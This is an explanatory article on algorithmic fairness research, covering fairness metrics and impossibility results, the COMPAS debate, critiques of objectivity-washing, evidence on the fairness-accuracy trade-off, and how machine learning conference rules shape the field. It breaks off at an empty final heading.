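# Academic incentives and claims of objectivity in algorithmic fairness research

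## Fairness metrics, machine learning conferences and the complaint about them

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether decisions made or aided by algorithms treat people and groups fairly, and how to change them when they do not. These decisions include who gets a loan, a job interview or release on bail. The field took its present shape after about 2011, mostly inside computer science, and much of its output consists of fairness metrics, which are formulas that score how differently a model treats groups or individuals. Critics inside and outside computer science argue that conference rules, careers, funding and citation favour papers that turn fairness into a number to optimise, and that such numbers make contested social judgements look like scientific findings.

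### Four fairness metrics

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, often just yes and no. To build one for loans, a bank starts with records of past borrowers' income and debts and whether they repaid. A learning program searches for the rule that best reproduces the recorded outcomes, and the bank then applies that rule to new applicants. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the outcome.

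A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or a researcher singles out to forbid or check for unequal treatment. Deleting it from the data does little to prevent such treatment, because other features can stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings and dismiss "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because of them.

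In the formulas below, A is the protected attribute, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom".

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the same share of each group gets a yes:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity holds when the same share gets a yes among those who would in fact repay:

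$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=1)$$

Equalised odds is stricter. It extends the same demand to the people who would default, so that both kinds of error are equally common in the two groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Calibration applies to models that produce a score R, such as a probability of repayment, before anyone turns it into a yes or a no. It holds when the score means what it appears to mean in every group, so that of the people with a score of 0.7, seven in ten repay:

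$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=r\quad\text{for every score } r \text{ and group } a$$

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) uses a looser version, which requires only that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, regardless of group.

An invented example shows how equalised odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in one group and 40 in the other would repay. A classifier that predicts perfectly approves those 60 and 40. This satisfies equalised odds, since everyone who would repay gets a loan and no one else does, but it violates demographic parity because the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The bank could restore parity by approving 50 applicants from each group, but it would then refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not.

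Whether that is an injustice or a remedy depends on why the repayment rates differ, which none of the four formulas takes into account. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that any test based only on outcomes, predictions and group membership, including their own, will give the same result for some pairs of situations that people may judge quite differently.

### Why no score can satisfy them all

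Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can almost never meet three reasonable conditions at once: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people with the outcome. Even meeting them approximately requires data that nearly fit one of those two cases.

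Chouldechova reached a similar result for tools that label criminal defendants high or low risk, by way of one line of algebra:

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool had the same PPV and the same FNR for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would make its FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. A more accurate algorithm would still be unable to equalise all three measures unless it predicted perfectly.

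Someone therefore has to choose which equality matters, and the theorems do not determine that choice. Kleinberg and colleagues say they offer no recommendation on it. Chouldechova reminds readers that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### How the field formed

Almost all of this had happened before in educational testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traced the earlier episode to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to ask whether admission and hiring tests discriminated in ways that were now illegal. In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal answer, which was that a test is biased against a group if predictions made from it are consistently too low for that group's members. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness is a property of how a test is used, not of the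 test itself.

In the same year, Richard Darlington put the competing criteria into a common notation and proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or group and outcome are uncorrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later. Nancy Cole's 1973 criterion is the same as equal opportunity, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick formulated equalised odds in 1976.

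According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the work stopped just after March 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. The field had many criteria but no agreed way to choose one. Robert Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. Petersen and Novick advised against the parity criteria they had just catalogued, and proposed that selection procedures count the social value of reducing disadvantage as part of what they maximise. In 2001, Cole looked back on the whole effort and called its results "ultimately disappointing".

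The US employment service acted before the theory was settled. In 1981, without public debate, it began ranking each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned the method in 1991 after years of controversy.

Computer scientists returned to the question in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which appeared at a theory conference in 2012. Its principle is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Formally, the difference in how it treats any two people, x and y, may not exceed d(x, y), a measure of how unlike they are for the task at hand. Finding the most useful classifier that respects this limit is then a standard optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the moral judgement lies entirely in the choice of d. They want the measure to be public and open to continual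 revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* brought public attention to algorithmic fairness in 2016. It investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

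Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both findings. ProPublica and Northpointe had used different metrics, and an imperfect tool could not satisfy both because the groups had different base rates.

Hardt and colleagues published equal opportunity and equalised odds that October, together with a procedure for adjusting any trained model to satisfy them. The procedure applies different cut-offs to different groups and doesn't require rebuilding the model. They also saw it as a merit that their criterion gets easier to meet as predictions improve, "aligning fairness with the central goal in supervised learning". A machine learning researcher could work on fairness on those terms without leaving the field.

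In February 2018, a workshop series that had been running for several years grew into a conference, FAT*, later renamed FAccT. According to ACM FAccT's press release, the conference at New York University's law school would include 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, and more than 450 people from computer science, law, social science and policy were expected to attend. FAccT remains the field's main interdisciplinary venue.

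Fairness papers also go to large general conferences, such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) describes a lasting division between newer venues such as FAccT, which encourage work with social scientists and affected communities, and the traditional conferences, which have opened mainly to computational research on fairness. Another new venue, the Symposium on the Foundations of Responsible Computing, is specifically for mathematically rigorous work.

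### How a paper gets published

Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, whereas researchers in most other sciences present work at conferences before publishing it in journals. Reviewers at selective computer science conferences assess complete papers, the accepted ones appear in the proceedings, and many authors never submit the work to a journal. The usual justification is speed. A journal may take a year or more to reach a decision, by which time a machine learning result can be out of date, while conferences announce decisions on a fixed date a few months after submission.

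Hiring and promotion committees now look for papers at a handful of selective venues, and someone who finishes a doctorate in machine learning without such a paper is at a disadvantage when looking for a research job.

A conference first issues a call for papers, which lists topics and a deadline. Authors upload a manuscript, usually with their names removed. The organisers send it to volunteer reviewers, commonly three or four, many of whom also have papers under review at the same conference. Reviewers write comments and give scores within a few weeks. At the large machine learning conferences, authors then have a short period to reply, the reviewers confer, a senior reviewer called an area chair makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide.

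Conferences normally either accept or reject a paper, whereas a journal editor can ask for another year of work and then reconsider it. Conference reviewers who want substantial changes mostly have to vote for rejection, after which the authors revise the paper and submit it to the next conference. The process is also quick. For the first FAT*, held in February 2018, authors registered their papers by 29 September 2017, submitted them by 6 October and delivered final versions by 17 December, ten weeks after the submission deadline.

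### Selection and concealment

Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, described "a new corporate-sponsored field of research" that proposes to formalise the elusive ideal of fairness as a mathematical property of algorithms. That description combines a complaint about who funds the research and what work their money encourages with a complaint about what happens to an ideal when it is written as an equation. Critics often make both complaints together, but different evidence is relevant to each.

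The selection claim is that incentives decide which fairness work gets done. For example, a doctoral student who cares about bail decisions could develop a new constraint for a classifier and test it on public data before the next deadline, or spend a year interviewing people whom judges have kept in jail. According to this claim, deadlines, reviewers, supervisors and funders push so many students toward the classifier that the literature comes to consist largely of such papers, whatever their authors first wanted to know.

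Fahimi and colleagues analyse this pressure using the concept of a "doable problem" from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories. A problem is doable when it fits the experiment, the laboratory and the outside world on which the laboratory depends. On this view, computer scientists may fully accept the critics' arguments and still find socially oriented projects hard to carry out.

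Psychometricians studying test fairness in the 1970s arrived at the same formulas while publishing in journals rather than at machine learning conferences, so conference rules cannot fully explain a turn to metrics. Quantitative training may be enough to produce one, and so may a law that makes institutions want a test they can apply. To support the selection claim, a critic has to show that rewards shift the mix of research beyond what researchers' skills and interests would have produced anyway.

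Critics claim that a fairness metric hides the judgement behind it. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) argues that researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their normative ones implicit, so their normative conclusions can be unclear or contradictory. Hardt and colleagues, for example, use only the statistics of outcomes, predictions and groups, partly to avoid "subjective interpretation". But requiring equal treatment only among people with the same recorded outcome means deciding that the record shows who deserves what. In the COMPAS data, the record shows new criminal charges, which depend on the police and prosecutors as well as on the defendant.

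Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, extends the concern about formulas to working practice. Widder argues that quantified tools such as model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's performance, give AI ethics as a project more authority and people who speak from experience correspondingly less.

The claim that conferences crowd out other kinds of research and the claim that fairness papers conceal value judgements could each be true without the other. The paper by Dwork and colleagues is as formal as any in the field, and it states openly where the value judgement lies and who should be able to dispute it. If every fairness paper did the same, conferences might still crowd out other research, but the value judgements would not be concealed. Conversely, if the field rewarded interviews and equations equally, some papers could still present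 a moral choice as a measurement. Counts of accepted papers, hiring records and funding data can help test the first claim. Testing the second requires a close reading of what papers state and leave out, and evidence of how readers interpret the numbers.

### Objectivity-washing, fairwashing and ethics washing

Objectivity-washing, which the concealment claim describes, means presenting a contestable value judgement as a neutral scientific result by stating it as a number or a proof, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The term has no established first use, and critics usually make this argument under other names, the closest being "mathwashing". Zona-M's *Always beware of mathwashing* (2020) quotes a definition of mathwashing as the misconception that algorithms are automatically neutral because they involve mathematics, a misconception that lets companies hide behind algorithms.

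Some researchers in the field also share this idea. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, call the demand for fair algorithms "nearly meaningless" until society has made a long series of non-technical choices. These include which attributes to protect, how to group people by age, and what counts as a justified difference.

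Fairwashing means making an unfair system appear fair. Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word in *Fairwashing* (2019) for misleading explanations of models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. To demonstrate the danger, they built LaundryML, a tool that searches for simple sets of rules that closely imitate such a model and also score well on a fairness metric. A dishonest company could publish the rules as its explanation and keep using the original model. Regoli and colleagues note that the concept extends easily to fairness metrics, since a company could report whichever simple measure gives a good impression.

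Ethics washing is broader and concerns an organisation's conduct. Abeba Birhane describes it as "false or exaggerated practices or claims while failing to tackle genuine issues" in an entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

A lender could do any of these separately. It is ethics washing if the lender announces an ethics board but gives it no power. It is fairwashing if the lender knows that its model treats one group badly and publishes only the metric on which the model passes. Objectivity-washing can happen without bad faith. The lender's researchers might report that approval rates differ by only two percentage points between groups and call the model fair, without arguing that fairness requires equal approval rates. This would be objectivity-washing even if the model were fair and every figure in the report were correct.

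## How a question about fairness becomes an optimisation problem

Before anyone can report that a lender's approval rates differ by two percentage points, someone has to choose a decision to study, an outcome to predict, a set of records, the groups to compare and a metric. The researcher then solves an optimisation problem by searching for the model that makes the fewest errors while keeping the metric within a limit. The earlier choices have already settled most of the social questions.

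### Five choices before the mathematics

A researcher who starts by asking which applicants should get a particular loan accepts the loan, its interest rate and the lender's aims as given. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) describes a credit-scoring algorithm tuned to distribute sub-prime loans fairly. These are expensive loans for people with poor credit, so the algorithm distributes bad deals fairly across groups. Similarly, a ride-hailing company could match drivers with riders evenly across groups while keeping every driver's pay low.

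At this point, researchers also tend to stop considering whether to build a model at all. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this the solutionism trap, one of five traps for researchers who consider a model apart from the people and institutions around it. Someone who sets out to build a fairer bail score has usually passed over simpler policies that might make the score unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with nonviolent crimes.

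The next step is to choose the target, the outcome that the model will predict. No database has a column for "good employee", so an employer who wants personable sales staff may predict sales figures instead. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows this kind of substitution inside a large American e-commerce company. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews.

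A subsidiary, described under the pseudonym CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the "quality" of these leads. The business team decided that a good lead was one that a dealer would finance, and since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of leads and only as ranges. According to market analysis and company lore, a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances, so the task became predicting who was above 500. For people whose recorded range included scores on both sides of 500, the models did barely better than chance, and the company halted the project.

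The two versions of the task raise different questions of fairness. Matching people to dealers would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, but almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a lender. The 500 threshold might have introduced dealers to people they had previously overlooked, but it would have shut out everyone below it. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer. The staff never debated the choice in terms of fairness, and it depended far more on what data they had and what more data would cost. This is one commercial project, which the researchers picked because the reformulation was especially visible in it, although they saw similar dynamics in others. Academics often start even later in the process, with a public dataset whose target someone else chose.

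When researchers choose a dataset, they choose whose account of the past to treat as true. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, arrest records contain label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcomes. This bias is hard to detect because researchers normally test a model on a held-back portion of the same records. When the training and test data share the same errors, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

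The researcher then picks the groups to compare. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes a model built for El Salvador's education ministry to find pupils likely to drop out. The ministry was worried about disparities by gender, age relative to school year, and urban or rural location. The study concentrated on pupils who were old for their year because the first models showed large disparities for them. In a project in Kansas, the same researchers counted people of other or unknown race, 0.4% of the data, as white. This is reasonable for so small a group, but it means the metric cannot show how the model treats them.

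Researchers also have a statistical reason to prefer a few large groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that scores for small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, vary so much by chance that audits often report disparities that are only noise.

The choice of metric decides which mistakes count. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest giving most weight to people in need who are missed if a programme offers help, and to people wrongly punished if it punishes. Selbst and colleagues warn of a formalism trap, in which a formula replaces an idea that also depends on procedure and context and that people can legitimately dispute. Their example is the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. In law, the employer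 may then answer that its selection method is job-related and necessary, and the challenger may respond by pointing to an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Computer scientists turned the threshold into a measure of bias and left out the rest of the procedure.

### The formula and what it leaves out

With those choices made, the problem fits on one line. With equal opportunity as the metric, it is:

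$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H} P\big(h(X)\neq Y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|P(h(X)=1\mid A=0,Y=1)-P(h(X)=1\mid A=1,Y=1)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

X stands for an applicant's features, and h is a model, chosen from a set of candidates H, that turns them into a yes (1) or a no (0). The first expression is the error rate, and ε is the largest gap between groups that the researcher will tolerate. Y was the true outcome in the definitions of the metrics, but in the formula it is the recorded outcome, because that is all the researcher has.

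Solving the problem for different values of ε gives a curve of the lowest possible error for each permitted gap. Researchers are still refining this approach. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), for example, proves that a rule with a separate cut-off for each group minimises a weighted count of errors.

A limit on the gap can only remove models from the search, so adding one either raises the lowest error on the researcher's data or leaves it unchanged. If a fairer model would describe the world more accurately than the records do, measuring error against those records will not show it.

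A researcher could just as well minimise the gap subject to a limit on error, which would normally trace the same curve. Cooper and Abrams (2021) observe in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* that researchers nonetheless write about the "cost of fairness" and hardly ever about the "cost of accuracy". In their view, this makes fairness the goal that has to be justified.

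Nothing in the formula refers to lending, so the same code will run if X is a criminal record and Y is a new arrest. Computer scientists learn early to value code that they can reuse, but a method designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues call this danger the portability trap.

The formula also covers only the model's output. A risk score may come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage, but judges sometimes overrule the score, and the guarantee does not cover their decisions. This is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a new tool changes that system. A judge who sees a score for dangerousness at every sentencing may come to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score.

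Selbst and colleagues write as members of the field and call most of its individual papers "excellent on their own terms". They advise researchers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's response, in the system they analyse. Their paper explains the traps through examples but does not count how many papers fall into them.

### A loan example with errors in the records

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, 60 of whom would repay, but the records wrongly list 20 of B's repayers as defaulters. Cooper and Abrams give redlining as a real, though simplified, example of such an error. This American practice of denying loans to qualified black applicants left them marked as likely defaulters.

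One model matches the records exactly and approves 60 people in A and 40 in B. Another approves all 120 people who would really repay. The results depend on whether an observer judges the models by the records or by the truth:

| | Record-matching model, judged by the records | Record-matching model, judged by the truth | Truth-matching model, judged by the records | Truth-matching model, judged by the truth |
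|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Approvals in A and B | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Share of repayers approved in A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 67% | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Share of defaulters approved in A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 33% | 0% and 0% |

Judged against the records, the record-matching model is perfectly accurate and satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, yet it refuses a third of B's good borrowers. The truth-matching model appears ten percentage points less accurate. It also fails equalised odds, because the 20 people it rightly approves are recorded as defaulters. Of the earlier metrics for yes-or-no predictions, only demographic parity rates the better model higher, because it does not use the recorded outcome.

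A researcher with only the records would find that equal approval rates reduce accuracy by ten percentage points. This apparent loss is entirely due to 20 of the 200 labels being wrong.

Imposing parity would not necessarily correct the unfairness. Measured against the records, approving 40 people in each group lowers accuracy by the same ten points as approving 60 in each, although it means turning away 20 good borrowers in A. Even if the model approves 60 in each, it still has to identify the 20 people in B who were wrongly recorded as defaulters. If nothing in the data distinguishes them from B's 40 real defaulters, the model would be choosing at random, and only about seven of the 20 extra approvals would go to people who repay. Its true accuracy would then be about 87%, below the 90% it had without the constraint. Correcting the records, or finding information that identifies the wronged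 applicants, would help more than a constraint.

### What Cooper and Abrams say the papers leave unstated

Cooper had already complained in a workshop paper, *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, that fairness researchers leave their moral assumptions implicit. Cooper and Abrams examine the trade-off papers for such assumptions. The most basic one they find is that accuracy and fairness are opposed.

Another assumption is that fairness means strict numerical equality. Affirmative action is a counterexample, because it departs from comparing test scores point for point in order to make up for earlier disadvantage. A metric that rewards only equal rates cannot account for that aim.

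They also object to measuring accuracy and fairness without regard to history. Many papers acknowledge that the labels reflect past discrimination, then treat the same labels as true when scoring a model. If the accuracy score depends on past unfairness, they write, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness becomes a trade-off between unfairness and fairness, which is "tautological". Such measurements also leave out later effects. A 2017 study of bail decisions by Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted immediate costs and benefits, although detaining someone may make a later arrest more likely.

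The last assumption concerns the popular remedy of collecting more data about the disadvantaged group so that the model can predict its members' outcomes better. Cooper and Abrams reply that data collection is often surveillance, and that American authorities have long watched black people, Muslims and other minorities more closely than everyone else. Under this remedy, the group that the model treats worse must give up more privacy.

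*Where Is the Normative Proof?* also discusses a survey by Srivastava and colleagues to learn which fairness metric best matched participants' own idea of fairness. They proposed using that metric and called the work descriptive. Cooper objects that it assumes people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it, and cites the American dispute over affirmative action as a reason to doubt both assumptions.

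Both papers recommend writing down the moral assumptions and then varying them, as an economist might change an assumption to see whether a result still holds. For example, someone who proposes collecting more data could add a limit on surveillance to the problem and check whether the proposal still looks good.

Cooper and Abrams read selected papers closely rather than sampling or counting, so their work shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The word "unstated" also fits one of their main examples poorly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that "we assume policymakers would prefer the one that maximizes immediate utility", which is an explicit value judgement, even if Cooper and Abrams disagree with it. The strength of Cooper and Abrams's charge of tautology depends on how biased the labels are in each case, and where the labels are sound, fairness and accuracy may really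 conflict.

### How often fairness costs accuracy

Rodolfa and colleagues looked for the conflict in four practical problems:

- choosing people at risk of jail for mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas
- choosing apartment buildings for safety inspections in San Jose, California
- finding pupils likely to drop out in El Salvador
- finding teachers' appeals likely to go unfunded on DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site

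The first three were projects with public agencies, while the fourth used public data and an imagined programme. Each programme had room for a fixed number of cases, such as 500 people in Kansas. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. For fairness, they compared groups by recall, the share of all cases with that outcome that the programme selected. They set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall, then tested the cut-offs on later data.

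Without the adjustment, disparities ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in Kansas to a 250% disparity in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these disparities. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems, and these changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84.

The researchers suspect that scarcity explains much of this. When a programme can help only the few highest-scoring people, those just above and just below the cut-off are all fairly likely to have the outcome, so exchanging some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger losses where programmes have more places, or where the data predict much less well for one group. They also tested only one kind of fairness metric. They still measured accuracy as agreement with the records, and in Kansas the record was a jail booking,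 which depends on the police. The study is good evidence that fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy as usually measured, but it does not test Cooper and Abrams's objection to that measure.

Property tax provides a more trustworthy record because houses eventually sell, and the sale price can be compared with the estimate. American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, but assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million sales in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. They defined assessments as fair if they did not overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

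In one experiment, they gave simple valuation models more facts about each property. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and rose together in 907 of them. In another experiment, they added census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing valuations. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, rising together in 229 and moving in opposite directions in nine. Because the census data were already public and described areas rather than individuals, using them avoids much of the surveillance that worries Cooper and Abrams.

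These gains came from better information rather than a limit on a metric, and current valuations could still improve a great deal. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs between accuracy and fairness might appear once assessors are close to the best achievable model. They also describe how appeals can create one today. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Because successful appeals mostly correct overvaluations of expensive homes, they can make the tax roll more accurate but less fair.

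Recent theory helps explain how both patterns are possible. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider models whose scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and unequal errors between them, always equals the following total:

$$\text{mean squared error}\times\text{difference in group prevalence between the outcome classes}$$

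The difference in prevalence measures how much more common a group is among, say, people who default than among people who repay. A more accurate model has less total unfairness, so Elzayn and Goldin regard accuracy and fairness as complements. At a given level of accuracy, however, reducing one kind of unfairness increases the other. Total unfairness is zero only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

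*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues formally that some conflict will remain. If even the best available rule makes unavoidable errors for some group, those errors force a trade-off between overall performance and equality. Even when a perfect rule exists, no learning method can reliably find a rule with low disparity from a limited sample, because the rule it learns may do well overall but badly in some small part of the population. The paper concludes that "good data alone does not guarantee fairness", which counts against the idea that label bias explains everything.

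*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a conference draft, sets out three conditions for a real trade-off. The fairness metric must not incorporate accuracy, the recorded outcome must closely track what the decision-maker cares about, and the record must be unbiased. Detecting skin cancer can meet all three, since a biopsy settles whether a lesion is malignant. Forcing a model to report cancer equally often in light-skinned and dark-skinned patients would then mean missed cancers or needless biopsies. Predicting reoffending fails the third condition because the record shows rearrest, and a meta-analysis that Cofone cites found that police are consistently more likely to arrest black suspects than white ones.

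Cofone's first condition is wrong as stated. It implies that equalised odds can never reduce accuracy, because the metric consists of error rates. But error rates can be equal without being low. Suppose a model recognises 90% of good borrowers in one group, and no available model recognises more than 70% in the other. Equalising the rates then requires refusing more good borrowers in the first group. Smith and colleagues list equalised odds among the criteria that often lower accuracy when researchers enforce them.

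The draft is more convincing on what lawyers and computer scientists call model multiplicity. Many different models usually predict a given outcome about equally well, and some treat groups much more evenly than others. A lender can therefore often find a less discriminatory model with little or no loss of accuracy, just by looking for one.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) applies the argument about biased records to COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated. In a summary from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, Cofone says that such models worsen existing racial bias by about 20%. The paper concludes that fairness constraints on COMPAS "do not reduce the type of accuracy that matters". The accuracy that matters here is in predicting reoffending, but no court or police database records all reoffending. How much a constraint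 corrects, and whether it corrects too much, therefore depends on an estimate of how far arrests misrepresent crime.

On this evidence, the trade-off is real but not inherent. Its size depends on the metric, the quality of the records, how many people a programme can serve and how much the existing model could be improved.

### The formalists' reply

Researchers who favour formal methods can point out that mathematical work helped to discredit the idea of an inherent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Dutta and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under certain ideal conditions, a classifier can be optimal for accuracy and equal opportunity at the same time. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* discusses this result. Wick and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers blame biased labels for unfairness, then forget about the bias when they evaluate a model. Cooper and Abrams call that paper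 a notable exception and mention others that replace numerical equality with social welfare.

Other formal work addresses the omission of future effects and context. Overdorf and colleagues acknowledge that some research on fairness in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, accounts for how decisions change the environment. Ferrara models the networks through which people gain visibility and opportunity. Formal researchers also seem to have read their critics. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) cites Cooper and Abrams, along with a paper on whether fairness constraints can improve accuracy when the data are biased.

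The stronger part of the reply is that a critic can attack a stated objective more easily than an unstated one. Bakker and colleagues, working on how much data to collect about each person, assigned a cost to every feature. Cooper and Abrams could then object that the costs were the same for everyone, even though disclosing gender identity is a greater burden for a transgender person than for others. At CarCorp, by contrast, a researcher had to be inside the company to trace how "quality" had come to mean a credit score above 500.

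This defence covers only the values that researchers write into the objective. Bakker and colleagues' costs were open to challenge because they were stated in the optimisation problem. The choice of target is harder to see, because the formula uses the same Y whether the target is a crime or an arrest.

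## What conference formats and reviewers select for

A researcher who wants to explain how caseworkers use a score, or why the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, needs enough pages and reviewers who think the explanation matters. The three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publish rules on page limits and reviewing.

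Two invented papers illustrate how the rules work. In the constraint paper, a doctoral student proposes a new limit on the gap in error rates between groups and tests it on three public datasets. In the welfare-office study, a researcher spends six months observing caseworkers in an office that scores benefit claims for fraud risk. The researcher interviews 30 of them and finds that they follow the score when short of time and otherwise ignore it. A claimant's outcome therefore depends as much on the day's workload as on the model.

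### Pages, deadlines and reviewers

In 2025, ICML automatically rejected any submission whose main text ran past eight pages, and it kept the limit in 2026. NeurIPS allows nine pages, including figures and tables. References and appendices don't count towards either limit. But NeurIPS tells reviewers that they don't have to read supplementary material, so an author can't rely on them reading an appendix.

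| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 8 pages | 9 pages |
| Deadline for full papers | 28 January | 6 May |
| Review period | 12 February to 12 March | 29 May to 25 June |
| Authors' replies | up to 5,000 characters per round | up to 10,000 characters per review, with no revised paper |
| Decision | 30 April | 24 September |

ICML grants extensions "in no circumstances", according to its call for papers. An author who misses the deadline can try another conference or wait for ICML's next deadline, which Huang, Mairal and colleagues give as 22 January in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

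The conferences are also very large. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper and four per reviewer. Many reviewers are authors who are required to review. ICML requires at least one qualified author from most submissions to serve as a reviewer, and ICLR requires anyone with three or more papers to review at least six. Area chairs have more to read. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao had 16 papers, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and expected to take the extra time from daily work and weekends.

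ICML says that submissions have grown exponentially while the supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. This makes scores noisier, which encourages authors to submit borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky, and those papers add to the reviewing load. The organisers of ICLR's blog-post track say that competitive and noisy reviewing also gives researchers an incentive to oversell their results.

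### The two papers under review

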